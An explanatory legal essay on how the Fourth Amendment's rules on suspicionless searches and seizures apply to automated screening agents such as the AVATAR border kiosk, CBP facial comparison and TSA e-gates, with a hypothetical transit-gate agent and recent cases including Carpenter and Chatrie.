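# Legal limits on suspicionless screening by automated agents

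## The rule that stops and searches need individual suspicion, and its exceptions

Suspicionless screening means stopping, questioning or searching people without a reason to suspect the particular person. At airports, for example, every passenger goes through security screening, whether or not anyone suspects them. In the United States, the main legal limit on such screening is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution. Judges developed its rules for police officers, border agents and building inspectors. Governments now use automated agents for some of this work. These agents are software, sometimes built into a kiosk, gate or robot, that observes, identifies, questions or holds people without a human directing each encounter. How well the existing rules limit automated agents depends first on what they require of people.

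### What the Amendment forbids, and whom it binds

The first half of the Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures". The second half limits warrants, the written orders by which a judge authorizes a search or an arrest. A judge may issue one only on "probable cause", backed by a sworn statement, and it must describe the place officers will search and the people or things they may seize. A search is, roughly, a government intrusion on property or on a reasonable expectation of privacy. The government seizes a person when it restrains the person's freedom to leave or to end an encounter. The Amendment does not cover conduct that is neither a search nor a seizure.

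The Fourth Amendment's text does not settle how its ban on unreasonable searches and seizures fits with its warrant clause. In *United States v. Hartwell* (2006), a Third Circuit decision on airport screening, Judge Samuel Alito, now a Supreme Court justice, explained that the Supreme Court reads the two in tandem, so officers need a warrant unless their search or seizure fits a recognized exception. The U.S. Courts' public guide, *What Does the Fourth Amendment Mean?*, starts instead from reasonableness, which judges decide by weighing the intrusion on the individual against legitimate government interests such as public safety. The second approach has gained on the first. According to the annotated Constitution in Justia's *Scope of the Amendment*, the rule requiring warrants with narrow exceptions no longer normally prevailed by 1992. The shift is decisive for mass screening because no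 judge could issue a separate warrant for each of several thousand travellers in a morning.

The Amendment binds only government, which includes federal agencies, states, cities and the people who act for them. A shop owner who makes every customer open a bag does not violate it. A private company comes under it when it takes over a government job. According to a National Academies legal digest on airport searches, when an airport gets federal permission to use a private security firm for passenger screening, the Amendment covers the firm's inspections as it covers those of federal screeners.

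### The searches the framers had in mind

The default rule grew out of objections to two eighteenth-century practices. In England, ministers issued general warrants, which named no particular person, place or object and let the bearer search and arrest as his suspicions led him. vLex's *Fourth Amendment, Historical Origins of*, an encyclopedia entry, describes a typical 1763 warrant for the unknown people behind No. 45 of *The North Briton*, a satirical journal. The officers searched at least five houses, arrested forty-nine people, most of them innocent, and seized thousands of books and papers.

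Customs officers in the American colonies carried writs of assistance to fight smuggling. The writs let the bearer enter any house to look for untaxed or forbidden goods and ordered every subject to help, as Justia's *Search and Seizure* explains. The officer did not need a particular reason to think the goods were there. In Paxton's Case (1761), the lawyer James Otis challenged the writs and lost, but John Adams, who was watching, later saw the dispute as the spark of the Revolution, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Searches and Seizures*. Most colonial courts afterwards refused to issue the writs, and eight states wrote guarantees against general warrants into their constitutions between 1776 and 1784, as *Fourth Amendment, Historical Origins of* recounts. James Madison proposed what became the Fourth Amendment in June 1789, and the states ratified it in December 1791.

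Historians and judges broadly agree that the framers wanted to end general warrants and writs of assistance. They disagree widely about what else the framers meant by the amendment's words, and neither Britain nor the states gave up general searches at once. This history therefore firmly supports a rule against roving searches at an officer's whim, but it gives weaker support to the claim that every search needs suspicion of a particular person.

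In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), repeated that the Fourth Amendment's basic purpose is to protect people against arbitrary invasions by officials. Police in Virginia had used a warrant to get Google's location data on phones within 150 metres of a robbed credit union, hoping to find the robber among their owners. The justices held that obtaining the data was a search. They sent the question of whether the warrant was reasonable back to the appeals court, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) reports. Another appeals court had already answered that question in a 2024 case, calling a warrant of this kind a general warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

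### From no suspicion to a warrant

An officer needs more suspicion to take more intrusive action. An officer with no suspicion may approach someone in the street and ask questions, as long as the person is free to ignore the questions and leave.

An officer ordinarily needs reasonable suspicion to hold a person, even for a minute or two. The standard comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). In 1963 Martin McFadden, a Cleveland police detective for 35 years, noticed two men on a street corner. They took turns walking past a row of shops, looking into the same window and returning to confer, about a dozen times in all over ten to twelve minutes. McFadden suspected that they were planning a robbery and might be armed. He followed them, identified himself as a police officer and asked for their names. When he got a mumble in reply, he spun one of them, Terry, around, patted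 the outside of his clothes and felt a pistol.

The Supreme Court refused Terry's request to keep the gun out of evidence. It held that the Fourth Amendment covers stops and frisks, and that an officer seizes a person whenever he restrains that person's freedom to walk away. But it allowed the pat-down on less evidence than an arrest requires. An officer must be able to point to specific facts, and rational inferences from them, that would lead a reasonably careful person to believe his action was appropriate. A hunch or good faith is not enough. Judges check whether the officer had grounds to begin and whether what he did stayed within those grounds. McFadden's search met both requirements, in part because he did not reach under anyone's clothing until he had felt a gun. Justice William Douglas dissented because he saw no probable cause to think that Terry was carrying a concealed weapon.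 The holding covered only the frisk of a suspect whom the officer reasonably believes to be armed, but by 1979 the Court also required reasonable suspicion for a brief stop for questioning.

Probable cause is a stricter standard than reasonable suspicion. It requires a fair probability that a person has committed a crime, or that a search will turn up evidence of one. Officers need it for an arrest and for most full searches. The trial judge in Terry thought it would stretch the facts too far to say that Officer McFadden had probable cause for an arrest before the pat-down, but found that the same facts justified the pat-down. The Supreme Court has declined to put a percentage on either standard.

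To search the most protected places, officers need both probable cause and a warrant. According to the U.S. Courts guide, searching a home without a warrant is presumptively unreasonable, with exceptions such as consent and emergencies. Cars get less protection, and officers can search one for evidence with probable cause alone.

Above the first level, each of these standards concerns a particular person. In *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court restated the default rule that a search or seizure is ordinarily unreasonable without individualized suspicion, meaning facts that point to a particular person as a likely wrongdoer. The Court added that such suspicion is not an "irreducible" part of reasonableness, but that it had made exceptions only in limited circumstances.

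### Where the government may screen everyone

Courts have accepted screening without suspicion in these settings:

- At checkpoints, police may briefly stop every car, or cars picked by a fixed rule, for aims closely tied to border control or road safety, or to ask drivers for help with a known crime.
- In administrative searches, officials may inspect premises under a regulatory scheme, such as a housing code or the rules for a closely regulated trade, without suspecting the particular owner.
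- Under the special needs doctrine, public bodies may search or test people for aims beyond ordinary law enforcement, as with random drug tests of student athletes and tests of railway workers after an accident.
- At the international border, officers may carry out routine stops and searches of people and goods, though, as Smith and Santamaria (2021) stress in *Searches and Seizures at the Border and the Fourth Amendment*, the Amendment still applies there.
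- At airports, screeners may search every passenger and bag, provided that they go no further than they need to in order to find weapons and explosives.
- At courthouses and other official buildings, guards may screen everyone who enters where the danger is real.

The boundaries between these categories are unclear. In *Hartwell*, an airport screening case, the trial judge found three separate legal grounds for the same search. The Third Circuit chose one of them, the administrative search, and then tested it with a formula borrowed from the checkpoint cases. It also observed that the Supreme Court had never ruled directly on airport screening and had mentioned it only in passing. One of those passing remarks, from *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), is also the usual authority for screening at public buildings. Justia counts special needs as the most important category of exception, but the late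 legal scholar William Stuntz, quoted in vLex's *"Special Needs" Searches and Seizures*, complained that little effort had gone into explaining what those needs are. Lower courts have nonetheless reached consistent results. Justia observes that exceptions have multiplied until the warrant requirement applies mainly to criminal investigations.

So asking whether a new kind of screening resembles airport screening is not much use. Courts need a way to tell an acceptable program from a modern writ of assistance, and the test they use most often comes from a case about a single pedestrian.

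### The balance in *Brown v. Texas*

On the afternoon of December 9, 1977, two El Paso police officers saw two men walking away from each other in an alley, in an area with heavy drug traffic. They stopped one of them, Brown, and asked him to identify himself and explain what he was doing. One officer later testified that the scene had seemed suspicious and that neither officer had seen Brown there before. Neither claimed to suspect him of a specific offence or to think he was armed. Brown refused to answer and told them they had no right to stop him. They frisked him and found nothing, then arrested him under a Texas statute that made it a crime to withhold one's name and address from an officer who had lawfully stopped him. A municipal court fined him $20 plus costs. He asked for a new trial in the county court, which fined him $45.

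A unanimous U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Brown v. Texas* (1979). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that judges assess a seizure short of an arrest by weighing the gravity of the public concern behind it, how far the seizure advances the public interest, and how severely it interferes with individual liberty.

*Hartwell* shows how a court applies the balancing test to a screening program. In 2003, Christian Hartwell set off a metal detector at Philadelphia's airport. A screener passed a handheld wand over him and located a solid object in his pocket, which turned out to be crack cocaine. The Third Circuit upheld the search. On the first factor, it had no doubt that preventing terrorist attacks on aircraft was of the highest importance. On the second, it reasoned that without a search nobody can tell which passengers might hijack a plane. It did not demand much proof that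 checkpoints work, because the Supreme Court leaves the choice among reasonable methods to accountable officials. It discussed the third factor, intrusiveness, at greatest length. Screeners had moved to a more intrusive step only when a milder one gave them a reason to. The search also happened in public, carried no stigma because everyone went through it, and was known to passengers in advance.

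The factors have no fixed weights, and a sympathetic judge can usually find a grave public concern. Reasonable judges also disagree about the same facts. In *Illinois v. Lidster* (2004), police had set up a roadside checkpoint to find witnesses to a fatal hit-and-run. Six justices thought the stops significantly advanced the investigation, while three considered the chance of useful answers "speculative at best".

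Burger accepted that preventing crime is a weighty aim and was willing to assume that demanding identification serves it to some degree. Brown still won, because the Supreme Court did more than balance the state's interests against his liberty. It also required a seizure to rest either on specific, objective facts about the individual or on a plan with explicit, neutral limits on what individual officers may do. Texas did not claim to have such a plan, and the officer could point to no such facts. Walking through a neighbourhood that drug users frequent did not set Brown apart from anyone else there. Without objective criteria, Burger wrote, the risk of arbitrary and abusive policing "exceeds tolerable limits". Suspicionless screening is possible because this requirement lets a neutral plan stand in for suspicion.

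Purpose is also separate from the balancing test, and courts usually consider it first. In *Edmond* the Supreme Court struck down short, closely scripted drug checkpoints because their primary purpose was ordinary crime control, without deciding whether the gain outweighed the inconvenience. If the purpose is acceptable, as in *Lidster*, the Court then weighs the three factors, and a program can still fail at that step.

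A court that reviews a screening program therefore asks what the program is for, how heavily it intrudes on people relative to what it achieves, and how much discretion it leaves to the person in the field. Judges framed all three questions with human officers in mind. In *Edmond* they found the purpose in a police chief's written orders and in roadside signs, and declined to probe the minds of the officers on duty. In *Lidster* they measured intrusion by seconds of contact with police, and expected limited police resources and drivers' anger at traffic jams to keep checkpoints from spreading. In *Brown*, Burger warned against the unchecked judgment of "officers in the field".

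## What automated screening agents do

An officer at a checkpoint watches people approach, finds out who they are, questions them, and holds anyone who does not satisfy her, often within a few seconds. Software can take over one of these jobs and leave the rest to people. Which job it takes over matters because holding people ordinarily requires suspicion, while watching and questioning them does not.

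Governments have gone furthest in automating observation. Companies such as Flock Safety and Axon have installed hundreds of thousands of cameras that read the license plates of passing cars, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Flock is Just the Beginning* (2026), and the Border Patrol has its own license-plate program. Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* describes police use of software that flags objects or activity in recorded video. Automated identification, mostly by comparing faces, has become routine for people who fly into the United States. Automated holding is mostly limited to airport gates that stay shut until software matches a face to a document. People still do almost all questioning. The best-documented American attempt to automate it, in Nogales, Arizona, lasted only from 2011 to 2012.

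### The virtual officer at Nogales

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which inspects people and goods entering the country, runs "trusted traveler" programs that let people it has already vetted pass through faster. One of them, SENTRI, gives members their own lanes at the Mexican border. An applicant fills in an online form, passes a check against criminal, immigration and terrorist databases, and then answers 20 standard questions from an officer. The appointment, including documents, fingerprints and a photograph, took about 20 minutes, and an officer completed eight to ten a day. Applications were growing much faster than staff.

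A research centre led by the University of Arizona, with funding from the Department of Homeland Security, had a prototype kiosk called AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth-Assessment in Real-Time), which had an animated face on a screen. *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*, by Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues, reports that the team had six weeks to adapt it before the first test.

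Applicants first learned that the kiosk was a research project and that they could decline. Those who agreed went into an office at the enrollment centre and pressed a red button. The face introduced itself and asked for the applicant's name. It then asked whether the applicant had ever used other names, lived at the address on the form, had ever used illegal drugs, or had ever broken a customs or immigration law. The software recognized only the words "yes", "no" and "repeat", so the team had rewritten the officers' open questions as yes-or-no questions. Each answer determined which question came next.

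The kiosk's full design called for cameras, microphones and an eye tracker. At Nogales the software scored only the voice, partly because voice was the easiest signal to add in the time available. In Scientific American's *Avatar Officer Installed at Arizona-Mexico Border Station*, developer Aaron Elkins said the software looked for changes in rate, volume, pitch and intonation, which may accompany uncertainty or mental effort. He said the kiosk was not designed to show that anyone was lying.

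The software compared each answer with the same person's other answers, not with a population average, so someone who was tense throughout would not stand out. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not protect an honest applicant who tenses up at one question, such as the one about drugs.

AVATAR referred every applicant to an officer, whose tablet showed each answer with a colour beside it. In the first version, green meant normal, orange meant that one vocal measure had strayed far from the applicant's baseline, and red meant that more than one had. The officer then held the usual interview and chose which flagged answers, if any, to pursue. AVATAR did not accept or reject applicants itself.

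### What the field tests found

In the first test, which began in December 2011, the kiosk interviewed 134 applicants in English. In the second, in August 2012, it interviewed 124, nearly half of whom chose the new Spanish version. The team had hoped for more than 1,000 interviews in the second round, but the kiosk stood in one officer's room, and her colleagues were reluctant to bring their applicants there.

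The software flagged 34% of answers as something other than normal in the first test and 39% in the second, or about five answers per applicant in each. In one interview it flagged 16 of 21 answers. The applicants had already passed a background check, and the program turned away few of the people it interviewed, so most of the flags are unlikely to have pointed to anything that mattered.

Nunamaker and colleagues left the accuracy of the software's scores for later studies, so it is unknown how many of its flags pointed to something. They found no difference in how often the software flagged American and Mexican citizens, or English and Spanish speakers, and concluded that the scoring was free of cultural bias. That conclusion goes too far, because without knowing who had answered truthfully, nobody could tell whether the software was wrong about one group more often than the other.

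The observers' notes are more informative than the statistics. The software repeatedly mistook "yes" for "no" and "no" for "yes", and sometimes counted background noise or a remark like "That's a good question" as an answer. It asked one woman to repeat herself nearly a dozen times, until the interview ended early. Another woman realized that she should have answered differently but could not go back. The officers had no formal training on the system. Some did not know that the tablet application existed, and one thought that "voice quality" measured how well the microphone had picked up the speaker. Other officers interviewed applicants before sending them to the kiosk, which doubled the work the machine was supposed to reduce.

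The tests showed that a machine could complete a scripted interview and that people would talk to it. No applicant refused in the first test, but each was asking a favour of the agency whose officer was in charge of the interview, so this is weaker evidence of willingness than it seems.

Over the next few years AVATAR was tested in several places but not permanently deployed. In December 2013 it had a five-day field test at Bucharest's main airport with Frontex, the EU's border agency, according to the University of Arizona's *BORDERS' Avatar on Duty in Bucharest Airport* (2013). Canada's border agency also helped to test it, according to Norman's *Lie detector technology tested by customs in Canada* (2017). Elkins still called the system "fully ready for implementation" in San Diego State University's *Lie-detecting Kiosk Can Catch Deceptive Travelers* (2018). American authorities found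 it too slow, according to Privacy International's *US finds border AI kiosk system too slow for operational use*, which gives the research team's claimed success rate as 60 to 75%, meaning the kiosk would misjudge at least one person in four.

In 2019, an EU project called iBorderCtrl used a "virtual policeman" to question volunteers in a pilot involving Hungary, Latvia and Greece. A reporter for The Intercept (2019) took the test and saw the result only after filing a request under European privacy law.

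### The questioners of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 a CBP official, Edward Mays, announced an AI "meta-human", an animated figure that would converse like a person. Mays said a few months later, as Hansen reported for the trade publication MeriTalk, that the figure would start "inward facing". It would fill out support tickets for CBP's own staff, look up how they had solved earlier outages, and translate between speakers of different languages. CBP does not appear to have used it with travellers since.

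The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, has an AI agent that answers travellers' questions but does not question them. It handles 100,000 conversations a month, and its supplier, Salesforce, says it resolves 96% of inquiries without passing them to a person, according to Robles (2026), in *TSA uses AI agent to respond to 100,000 traveler conversations per month*. Its success shows that AVATAR's three-word vocabulary is no longer the obstacle, and that an agency could now use software to hold a real conversation with everyone in a queue.

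Adina Pantella, an executive director at CBP, has said the agency wants technology to take over administrative procedures so that officers can concentrate on a traveller's "purpose, intent, and behavior", CDO Magazine reported. This suggests that officers would still do the questioning.

### Faces and gates

By October 2026, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had checked more than a billion travellers by facial comparison, in which software compares a new photograph of a person with one already on file. It used the software on entry at every US airport with international arrivals and on exit at 66 airports, according to *CBP face biometrics reach 1B travelers checked in 25 years since 9/11* (McConvey, 2026). In 2025, a CBP official put the total at 803 million and the match rate above 99%, Identity Week reported. A federal rule issued in October 2025 lets the government photograph every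 noncitizen who enters or leaves the country, including children under 14 and people over 79, whom it used to exempt (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *CBP issues final rule to collect biometric information from noncitizens*).

The next step is to recognize travelers' faces without stopping them. In June 2026 CBP was testing cameras at six airports to recognize members of Global Entry, a trusted-traveler program, as they walk into the customs hall (Cudahy, 2026, *Global Entry trials new camera capture tech at 6 major airports*). Three months later it was looking for equipment to do the same at 38 terminals (Kimery, 2026, *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals*). Outside airports, federal immigration agents have a face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, on their phones.

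CBP's system also holds people indirectly, through officers who act on its results. Between May 2019 and September 2021, officers sent about 23,000 travellers to secondary inspection, a closer check away from the main line, because their faces did not match the photographs in their documents. Officers could once overrule the software, but CBP has since made referral mandatory for travellers aged 14 and over, according to HSToday's report on the findings of the department's inspector general.

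TSA's electronic gates themselves hold passengers. The agency introduced them in Atlanta in August 2025, and TSA (2025) said they compare a passenger's face, identity document and boarding pass "without the need for a human operator". CLEAR, a private company that sells faster identity checks, ran those first gates. According to Axios' *CLEAR, TSA to test biometric "eGates" at major airports* (2025), CLEAR said it cannot override TSA's decision about a passenger and does not open the gates by hand.

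By June 2026, Charlotte, Los Angeles and Reagan National airports were using self-service gates, and TSA was moving the officers who had checked documents to other parts of the checkpoint, according to ABC News' *New self-service TSA ID checks at some airports could help save time* (2026). Newark followed around the start of September. Passengers there step into a booth, where the system photographs them and compares the image with their passport picture on file. The gate usually opens within seconds, and TSA then screens the passengers and their bags as before. TSA says the gates save about three seconds per passenger, according to Cudahy's *TSA brings new 'e-gates' to Newark* (2026). Passengers can refuse both the photograph and the gate, so for now a gate that stays closed delays only people who chose to use it.

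### Why the law has had so little to decide

Police departments lag behind airports in using automated screening agents. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor who studies police technology, discussed AI agents in policing on a Center for Humane Technology podcast in September 2026. The center added a clarification that he had given a "theoretical account" of a tool police may use in future. Stateline likewise wrote of the "possible advent" of such policing. Its experts worry about a system that combines camera footage and databases to name a likely suspect. Such a system would do a detective's desk work, which is troubling, but it would not question or stop anyone in the street.

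No court appears to have ruled yet on an AI agent that questions or stops people, and there is no obvious plaintiff. The applicants at Nogales were volunteers, and the kiosk made no decisions about them. Passengers who dislike TSA's gates can go to an officer instead.

Location is an even better explanation for why twenty years of automation at ports of entry have produced almost no law about the machines, despite a great deal of experience with them. Governments built most of these systems at the border, where individual suspicion matters least. A traveller whom CBP's software fails to recognize cannot easily complain that it had no good reason to single him out, because an officer would not have needed one either. A court could uphold all of CBP's cameras on that ground without deciding anything about the same cameras in a railway station. TSA's gates are outside the border zone, but they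 do little more than check the identity of people who are about to go through a security search anyway.

### An invented example: the transit gates

The hard case is a machine that screens people who are going about their day. Suppose that a city installs an automated agent at its transit gates, which handle one million entries a day. This example is hypothetical, but each part of it resembles something real in an airport or at Nogales. The agent asks each rider two questions, in an exchange that takes ten seconds, while its sensors scan for weapons. The gate then opens for most riders but stays shut for those the agent flags.

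The imaginary city would question one million people a day. CBP screens about 390,000 air travellers a day nationwide, according to the Washington Examiner's *Air travel's future*. TSA expected a little over three million people a day at all its checkpoints on the busiest days of June 2026, about three times the city's total.

Questioning a million riders a day for ten seconds each would take human officers nearly 2,800 hours, or about 350 officers working eight-hour shifts without a break. Since riders arrive in two rush hours, the number needed would be several times higher. Few cities would pay for that many officers. Software removes most of this expense, which until now has protected riders as effectively as any legal rule.

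The agent would also collect two million answers a day. If it flagged them at the same rate as the kiosk at Nogales, it would flag about 700,000. If one flagged answer were enough to keep a gate shut, it would stop between 350,000 and 700,000 riders a day. The city would need a much stricter threshold, which someone would have to choose. Even if the agent stopped only one rider in a thousand, it would stop 1,000 people a day.

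A judge would want to know several things that the city's plan leaves open, including what the city hopes to find, what the two questions are, whether a rider may decline to answer and still travel, and how soon a person comes to a closed gate.

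## When automated screening counts as a search or seizure

A judge ruling on the imaginary city's transit gates would first have to decide whether the Fourth Amendment applies, and then whether the screening is reasonable. If the ten-second exchange at the gate is neither a search nor a seizure, or if the government is not responsible for it, the Amendment requires no justification for it.

### When questioning becomes a seizure

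In 1976 two federal drug agents at Detroit's airport watched Sylvia Mendenhall get off a flight from Los Angeles and thought she behaved like a drug courier. They approached her, identified themselves, and asked for her ticket and driver's license, which showed different names. They returned both and asked her to come to their office, where she agreed to a search that turned up heroin. In *United States v. Mendenhall* (1980), Justice Potter Stewart wrote that officers seize a person only if a reasonable person, in view of all the circumstances, would have believed that he was not free to leave. He listed possible signs of a seizure, including the threatening presence of several officers, a visible weapon, physical touching, and a tone of voice suggesting that the person had to comply. The agents' intentions mattered only if they conveyed them to her. Only one other justice joined this part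 of the opinion, but the Supreme Court soon adopted the test.

In *Florida v. Royer* (1983), detectives at Miami's airport also asked a passenger for his ticket and license, which the lead opinion found unobjectionable. But they kept both documents, told him they suspected him of carrying drugs, and asked him to come with them to a small room. He could not fly without his ticket, and the opinion concluded that by then the detectives had seized him.

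The free-to-leave test works badly for people who have their own reasons to stay. In *INS v. Delgado* (1984), immigration agents stood at the exits of clothing factories while their colleagues went from worker to worker asking about citizenship. The Court found no seizure, because the workers' duty to their employers was the main thing keeping them in the building. In *Florida v. Bostick* (1991), officers boarded a long-distance bus during a stopover and, without suspecting anyone, asked a passenger for his ticket and then for permission to search his luggage. He could hardly get off, because the bus was about to leave. The Court therefore asked instead whether a reasonable, innocent person would have felt free to decline the officers' requests or otherwise end the encounter.

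*United States v. Drayton* (2002) shows how much pressure police can apply under this version of the test without seizing anyone. Three officers boarded a bus in Tallahassee. One knelt on the driver's seat facing the passengers, one stood at the back, and one worked his way along the aisle asking to search bags, without telling anyone they could refuse. Six justices found no seizure, although the officer who asked the questions could recall only five or six passengers refusing in the past year.

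Questions alone are not a seizure, even when the person is already detained. In *Muehler v. Mena* (2005), police searching a house for weapons kept Iris Mena handcuffed for two to three hours, during which an immigration officer asked about her birthplace and immigration status. The Court held that the questions needed no separate justification because they did not prolong the detention. Under *Hiibel v. Sixth Judicial District Court of Nevada* (2004), a state may also punish a person for refusing to give his name during a lawful stop based on reasonable suspicion.

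### Kiosks, voices, chats and gates

A kiosk in a station hall does not seize anyone as long as people can walk past it. Most of Stewart's warning signs depend on officers being physically present, so they do not arise unless the agency stations officers near the kiosk. The kiosk's design can still turn a request into a command, for example if it keeps a traveller's passport until they answer the last question, as the detectives in *Royer* kept the ticket.

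The tone and script of a voice agent, whether it speaks from a loudspeaker or a patrol robot, can suggest that people must comply. Witnesses usually remember an officer's manner differently, but the agency could produce a recording of the voice agent and its instructions, so judges would find its tone and script easier to assess. A robot that follows people or blocks their way would come much closer to a seizure than one that only talks.

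Of all forms of automated screening, a phone chat is the easiest for the government to defend as not a seizure, since a person can close it from anywhere. *California v. Hodari D.* (1991) held that a show of authority seizes only someone who submits to it. A message ordering a person to wait where he is for the police might therefore be a seizure if he obeyed, but that conclusion would go far beyond the existing cases.

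A gate restrains people physically, and this can be a seizure even if no officer touches them. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), police had parked a truck across a highway to stop a stolen car, and the driver died when he hit it. The Court held that the government seizes a person when it ends his freedom of movement by means that it intentionally applies. It would therefore be an accident, not a seizure, if an empty police car slipped its brake and pinned a passer-by to a wall. Detaining the wrong person still counts, provided that the detention itself is deliberate. On this reasoning, the government may well seize a person when a gate stays shut because its software mistook one face for another, though not when the gate simply jams.

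A booth with closed doors on both sides confines the person inside, but a gate that only keeps a rider out of the station leaves her free to go home, and courts have been reluctant to find a seizure when officials merely deny someone entry. The city would rely on that reluctance and on *Bostick*. The rider could reply that in *Bostick* the bus timetable confined the passenger, whereas here the city built the barrier and opens it only to people who answer. If she refuses to answer, she cannot continue her journey. A car checkpoint is a seizure however short the stop, as in *Lidster*, although police may freely ask people on foot the same question. The rider has the better argument if every entrance has a questioning gate, but a much weaker one if she can use an ordinary gate beside the questioning one.

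If the gate does seize her, *Muehler* also weakens her case, because extra questions are not a separate seizure if they don't delay the gate's opening. A human officer's extra questions usually add time, but an automated agent can ask about anything while its sensors are still scanning.

### Whether people feel able to refuse a machine

The cases rest on judges' guesses about how free a reasonable person would feel, and the evidence suggests that judges overestimate it. In *Free to Leave?*, David Kessler (2009) asked 406 people in Boston how free they would feel to walk away if an officer approached them with questions. On a scale from one (not free) to five (completely free), the average was about 2.6 for a sidewalk and 2.5 for a bus.

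Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, compared what people predict with what they do. In a laboratory, an experimenter asked roughly 100 participants to unlock their phones and hand them over to be taken out of the room. Ninety-seven percent did. Of a similar number who only imagined the request, 14% thought a reasonable person would agree. Like the second group, a judge reading a police report can only imagine the request.

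People may find a machine easier to refuse. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues gave 27 people the dull job of renaming computer files by hand and told them that they could quit at any time. When participants wanted to stop, either a human experimenter or a knee-high humanoid robot urged them to go on. Of those with the human, 86% kept going for the full 80 minutes. Of those with the robot, 46% did, even though it had no power over them.

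Those who stay may also tell a machine more than they would tell a person. In *It's Only a Computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014), 239 people talked to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled it reported less fear of revealing things about themselves, and showed sadness more openly, than those who believed a person did.

These experiments suggest that a kiosk in a hall is less coercive than an officer in the same place. They provide little evidence about gates, because none of them involved a government machine that controlled something the participant needed. At a gate, the pressure comes from the barrier, and a rider who refuses screening cannot get through.

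### Sensors that reveal only contraband

Scanning a rider with the gate's sensors may be a search whether or not the gate seizes her. *Katz v. United States* (1967) introduced the test of reasonable expectations of privacy, and people have since had little protection for what they show to everyone. In *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a person cannot reasonably expect the sound of his voice to be unknown to others, any more than he can expect his face to be.

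A series of drug cases goes further and allows officials to examine closed containers. In *United States v. Place* (1983), agents took a traveller's suitcases and had a dog sniff them. The Court said the sniff was not a search because it left the bags closed and disclosed only whether they contained narcotics, but it held that keeping the bags for 90 minutes was an unreasonable seizure. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), freight company employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called the Drug Enforcement Administration, whose agent tested a trace of it on the spot. The Court held that a test that can show only whether a substance is cocaine invades no legitimate privacy interest. *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) applied the same reasoning to a dog that a trooper led around a car while a colleague wrote the driver a warning for speeding.

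An agency that argues its sensor is better than a drug-sniffing dog would have to show that the sensor reveals nothing lawful, and few sensors can meet that test. In *Caballes* the Court distinguished the dog sniff from a thermal imager aimed at a house, which could also have detected lawful activity. A weapons scanner that reacts to metal will also detect umbrellas and laptops. Even a perfect gun detector would reveal something that many Americans may lawfully carry, at least where the law does not ban guns on trains. In 1972 a federal appeals court held that screening people with an airport metal detector is a search because the detector's function is to disclose hidden metal.

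The dog cases also assume that an alert is accurate. Justice David Souter objected in *Caballes* that the infallible dog was "a creature of legal fiction", and pointed to a study Illinois had cited, in which dogs in tests gave false positives between 12.5% and 60% of the time. A mistaken alert leads officers to open a bag that holds only lawful private belongings.

Software that scores voices, like the kiosk at Nogales, fits neither line of cases well. The voice is public, but the score is supposed to reveal uncertainty or mental effort, which are not contraband and which a listener might not notice. Facial recognition raises a similar difficulty. Perea Jimenez (2021), in *The Fourth Amendment Limits of Facial Recognition at the Border*, separates verification, which checks a face against one document, from identification, which compares an unknown face with a database and returns a list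 of candidates. He argues that identification is a search only when the images an officer sees reveal intimate details of the person's life. On that view, the face check at TSA's electronic gates, which only verifies passengers, would not be a search.

### *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) is the main obstacle to arguing that nothing people do in public is private. Police investigating a string of robberies at Radio Shack shops obtained phone company records, without a warrant, of the cell towers to which Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected. The records logged his location 101 times a day on average. The Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of them was a search, even though Carpenter had moved about in public and a company had kept the records. Police could never have followed everyone all the time, but phone records let them trace people's past movements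 cheaply, including those of people nobody had suspected. The Court left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

*Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, answered that question. After a man robbed the Virginia credit union of $195,000 in May 2019, the police had little evidence except footage of him apparently talking on a phone as he approached. They obtained a geofence warrant, which covers the phones in a mapped area, here a circle around the building, rather than the records of a named suspect. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users who had been inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. The officers chose nine of them, and Google sent two hours of their movements, both inside and outside the circle. The officers then chose three and received their names, including Okello Chatrie's.

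Six justices agreed that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of them that the case followed from *Carpenter*. Google's Location History recorded a phone's position to within about 20 metres roughly every two minutes, and could show which floor of a building it was on. The government argued that two hours of data revealed too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be private, and that the Amendment does not exempt small intrusions. A two-hour limit does little to restrict police who can pick any two hours from a record of everything. Whether an officer has searched also does not depend on what he finds, because he cannot know that in advance.

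The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their expectation of privacy in what they voluntarily give to others, such as a bank. It argued that only about a third of Google's account holders had switched on Location History, so those who did had chosen to share their data. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument, noting that Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn the feature on and had warned some of them that their phones would not work correctly without it. It added that nearly everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something.

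Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there was a search but rejected the expectation-of-privacy test, which he thinks has no basis in the Constitution. He treated the location record as Chatrie's property, like a diary that Google was keeping for him. Justice Samuel Alito, in a dissent that Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett joined in part, stressed that the data covered a short period in a public place and that the user had chosen to share it.

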